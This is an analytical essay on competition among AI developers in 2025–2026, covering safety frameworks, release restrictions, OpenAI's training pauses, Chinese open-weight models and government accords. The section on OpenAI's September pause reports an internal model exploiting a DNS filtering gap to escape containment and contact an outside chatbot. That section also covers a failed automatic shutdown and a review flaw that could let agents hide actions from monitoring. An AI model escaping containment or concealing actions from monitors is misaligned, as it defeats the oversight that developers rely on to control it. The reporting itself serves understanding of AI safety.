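The promises to delay also take effect very late in AI development. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that its June and September 2026 models were below that level, so neither promise applied to them. In July it also narrowed the definition by clarifying that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress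 much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

An earlier change is harder to connect to rivals. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it required for dangerous models to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, because the main danger was many outsiders using a model without safeguards. That may be right, but the timing suggests that the coming launch influenced the decision. Anthropic did not mention a competitor in its explanation, so the change looks more like ordinary haste than a response to rivals.

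#### OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism.

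The last condition limits how far two companies could push each other to lower their safeguards. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above a rival's, a rival with the same rule couldn't use that as a reason to lower its own further. The condition offers little protection when a rival has hardly any safeguards, because OpenAI could make deep cuts and still be more protective. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because if a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, OpenAI could argue that almost any adjustment adds little to the risk.

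In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. The changes it announced at the time made its rules stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which had much weaker safeguards than the American models. So OpenAI tightened its rules when it might have tried to use the clause to loosen them.

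#### Google

Google has raised the same problem without spelling out a response. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's protection of its models is much less useful if others don't protect theirs. The September 2025 and April 2026 editions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* both say that some precautions reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations "provide similar levels of protection".

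That sentence is a reason for common rules, but Google could also use it as an excuse to weaken its own. So far it has not done so. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+* that in September Google raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability. Google also added tracking levels below its most serious thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for misaligned AI.

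### Project Glasswing and what followed

For 63 days, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found flaws faster than anyone could repair them. That period ended on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters against dangerous requests.

OpenAI probably gained something from the delay. For 47 of those days, its GPT-5.5 Pro was the best public model on Epoch's index. Anthropic had a model that was better at hacking, but most customers couldn't buy it. Chinese companies that depended on distillation gained nothing from the delay.

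A rival probably did not force Anthropic to end the restriction, since by its own forecast many other developers were still at least six months behind. By June, Anthropic also had filters that let it sell such a model more safely, and an obvious commercial reason to sell it.

Soon after 9 June, the US Commerce Department put Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 under export control, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been second only to Fable in one ranking of models for web development, so it became the highest-ranked model on that list that people could use. This is the best example in the period of a rival gaining from a restriction, though the government imposed the restriction, not the company. The interruption was short, since Anthropic was adjusting Fable 5's filters for its users by August.

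On 30 September Google, like Anthropic before it, withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now" and restricted access to it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two of the three leading companies had held back their best model within six months. Google may have copied Anthropic, or both may have seen the same danger in their own tests. In either case, a close competitor had also adopted a precaution that reduces sales, which is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts.

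### OpenAI's two training pauses

Keeping a model from customers doesn't protect anyone if it escapes during training. OpenAI's pauses are a better test of restraint because they slowed development itself.

#### August

The first pause came after two warnings. Hugging Face was broken into in July, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many jobs involving Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically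 because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI used the time to separate its training computers more strictly from the internet and to attack its own defences in search of weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring, which until then had covered only the work it considered riskiest. The new system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the run.

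These measures have a permanent cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It also reported that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes experts who estimate that the computing cost of investigating the break-in alone was $4 million to $15 million.

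Anthropic did not join the pause. On 14 August it had argued that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary for its own most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down while its closest competitor publicly declined to and both companies were preparing to go public, so staying ahead was not OpenAI's only concern.

But OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. Its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level, as Forlini notes, and breaking that promise weeks after a well-known break-in would have been embarrassing. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Competition for staff can therefore push a company towards caution as well as speed.

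#### September

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

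OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. During the pause, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a great deal of web software, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had realised that it closed a security hole, and the project had not released a new version.

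The August work was not enough, since a model escaped about a month after OpenAI announced the work. The evidence for the later repairs is also incomplete. Reuters reports that a review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

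#### Did the pauses cost OpenAI its place?

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch's index, a complete pause of that length would set a company back about one point, too little to detect. The actual pauses were only partial, because OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, other research and customer products.

The later scores are consistent with the pauses having set OpenAI back only slightly, since it roughly tied Anthropic's November record within about a week. Perhaps OpenAI would have been first without the pauses, but the lead had switched between companies before. The delay to OpenAI's largest training run could matter more than either pause, and the effects might not appear until the 2027 models.

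OpenAI was able to stop for less than four weeks because the pause was much shorter than its lead of several months over Chinese developers. It had no such lead over Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that "pacing" should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. By that measure, whether the company restarted because its defences were ready or because it was worried about falling behind matters more than how long it paused. Outsiders don't have the records to tell which it was.

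### Chinese developers and open weights

Z.ai reportedly delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. This is an important decision for an open-weight developer, because published weights can't be recalled. The delay probably lasted no more than about four months, since Z.ai released the previous model, GLM-5.2, in mid-June and Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking in October.

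The delay did not remove the model's dangerous abilities, since GLM-5.3 could still write working attacks on Firefox in October. A few months may have given defenders time to prepare, but there is no good evidence of how Z.ai or anybody else used that time. It is also unclear whether a rival gained from the delay. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro soon overtook other open-weight models, but Moonshot must have started work on it well before then.

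Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 11 days before publishing the weights. A company might use such a delay for safety checks, or just to sell access before anyone else can run the model, so a delay isn't always a sign of restraint. Moonshot's announcement that it had weakened the model's hacking ability is stronger evidence of caution.

### Reaction to a rival or ordinary haste?

Release dates are tempting but unreliable evidence of racing. OpenAI might have moved GPT-6.2 Astra's release forward when it saw Anthropic announce Fable 5.2. But companies that use similar methods and chips and sell to the same customers would often release models close together even if they ignored each other's schedules.

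OpenAI and Anthropic both have investors to satisfy, and in the summer of 2026 they were preparing to offer shares to the public. Freedman expected the length of any slowdown to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended. Market pressure includes competition and the need to earn enough to pay for data centres already ordered. To separate the effect of competition from that of the need for revenue, researchers would need to see whether managers shortened a test after learning of a rival's plans.

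Staff statements give some direct evidence of how companies think about their rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company felt great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He expected others to reach Astra's abilities, in line with the catch-up argument. But he concluded that developers should improve their safeguards and start building tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries".

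Companies that coordinate a slowdown take a legal risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call to slow development, and according to TechSpot this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a government to require or approve the agreement, even if each would keep to it willingly.

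### What governments said and agreed

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote. The warning supports the view that dangerous capabilities spread quickly, but the alliance's advice was mainly defensive. It told company boards to make sure their security would work during a real attack.

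President Trump told Axios at about the same time that "we're beating China by a lot". His government's export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how trying to protect a lead can encourage others to work around the restrictions. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Fugu Ultra is less independent than the advertisement suggests, because it switches between publicly available models, many of them American, and would lose some of them if American companies stopped selling their best models.

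The strongest evidence of an arms race in the strict sense is military. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes how the war in Ukraine has drawn China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into sharing battlefield lessons, drone production and supplies of parts. It judges that arms race dynamics in military AI are "already observable", and that wars between smaller powers are likely to speed them up by showing every government what the new weapons can do. These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size, and they concern drones and other battlefield systems rather than the competition to build the most capable general model.

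On 29 September, leading American companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's title does not mean that the signatories agreed to build or limit AI that exceeds human ability. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

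An arrangement like this can help with the problem in Anthropic's policy, because a company loses less by taking a precaution if its American competitors take it at the same time. But the commitments are voluntary and do not bind any Chinese company.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose rivalry matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

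### Is China racing for the same goal?

Many American officials and companies think competitors will reach the same dangerous capabilities. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Chinese companies release similar models only months after American ones, with some help from smuggled chips and, according to American security agencies, from distillation. This shows that Chinese developers want models as good as the American ones.

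Copying a rival's model doesn't show that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, because a company can do so to win customers. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and the distribution of its computing power gives some support to this view. A government running a crash programme would probably gather its scarce chips in one place, but China's are spread among many companies and foreign data centres, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger is far smaller than the largest American one. This is weak evidence, however, because export controls would scatter China's compute in much the same way, and a secret project might not appear in public estimates.

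China's official statements in November 2026 covered controlling AI as well as growth. The country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

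A government can publish such warnings and still race, as American leaders have shown. The essay might also be aimed at foreign readers, to slow the country that is ahead. Still, it is hard to say flatly that Beijing ignores the danger after reading the essay, and American officials can use it to test something specific in talks. The Allies failed to check on the German bomb project, which is a reason to look for better evidence now, such as spending, chip allocation and orders to companies. Intelligence agencies may have that evidence, but the public does not.

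### Does talk of a race create the race?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that politicians and companies use the idea of a race to oppose regulation. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rival. Vice President JD Vance, for example, warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Its supporters had warned that America would lose the race to China without it.

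Abiri rejects three assumptions behind this position: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. To dispute the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This gap is a difference in scores and doesn't measure how many months a lead would last, but the lags measured since then support his conclusion that leads are short.

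His case against the second assumption is weaker. He points out that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. But much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. OpenAI's security measures added costs and delays, and a law requiring them would do the same. Such a law may still be worthwhile, but it is better to acknowledge these drawbacks.

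Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites among the critics of the race narrative, calls it *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in the title of a 2025 paper. The argument is that such talk creates the race, because when American leaders announce that whoever wins will dominate, Chinese leaders conclude that they must not lose, and each side then points to the other's spending as proof that it was right. Something similar happened with the missile gap after Sputnik.

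The counterargument is that the rivalry does not depend on calling it a race. If American politicians stopped using the word, Chinese companies would still want to catch up because better models bring in customers, and armies would still want drones that work. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems. A government that ignored them because it considered the word "race" dangerous could leave its hospitals and power grids open to attacks using existing models.

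Both arguments can be right about different things. Companies would compete without any speeches, but a government believes it must reach superintelligence first largely because of what it thinks the other government intends, and speeches directly affect that. The rhetoric also has not stopped all regulation. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, the same year Congress considered banning such laws, and the White House accord came from an administration that had dismissed AI safeguards as a threat to American leadership.
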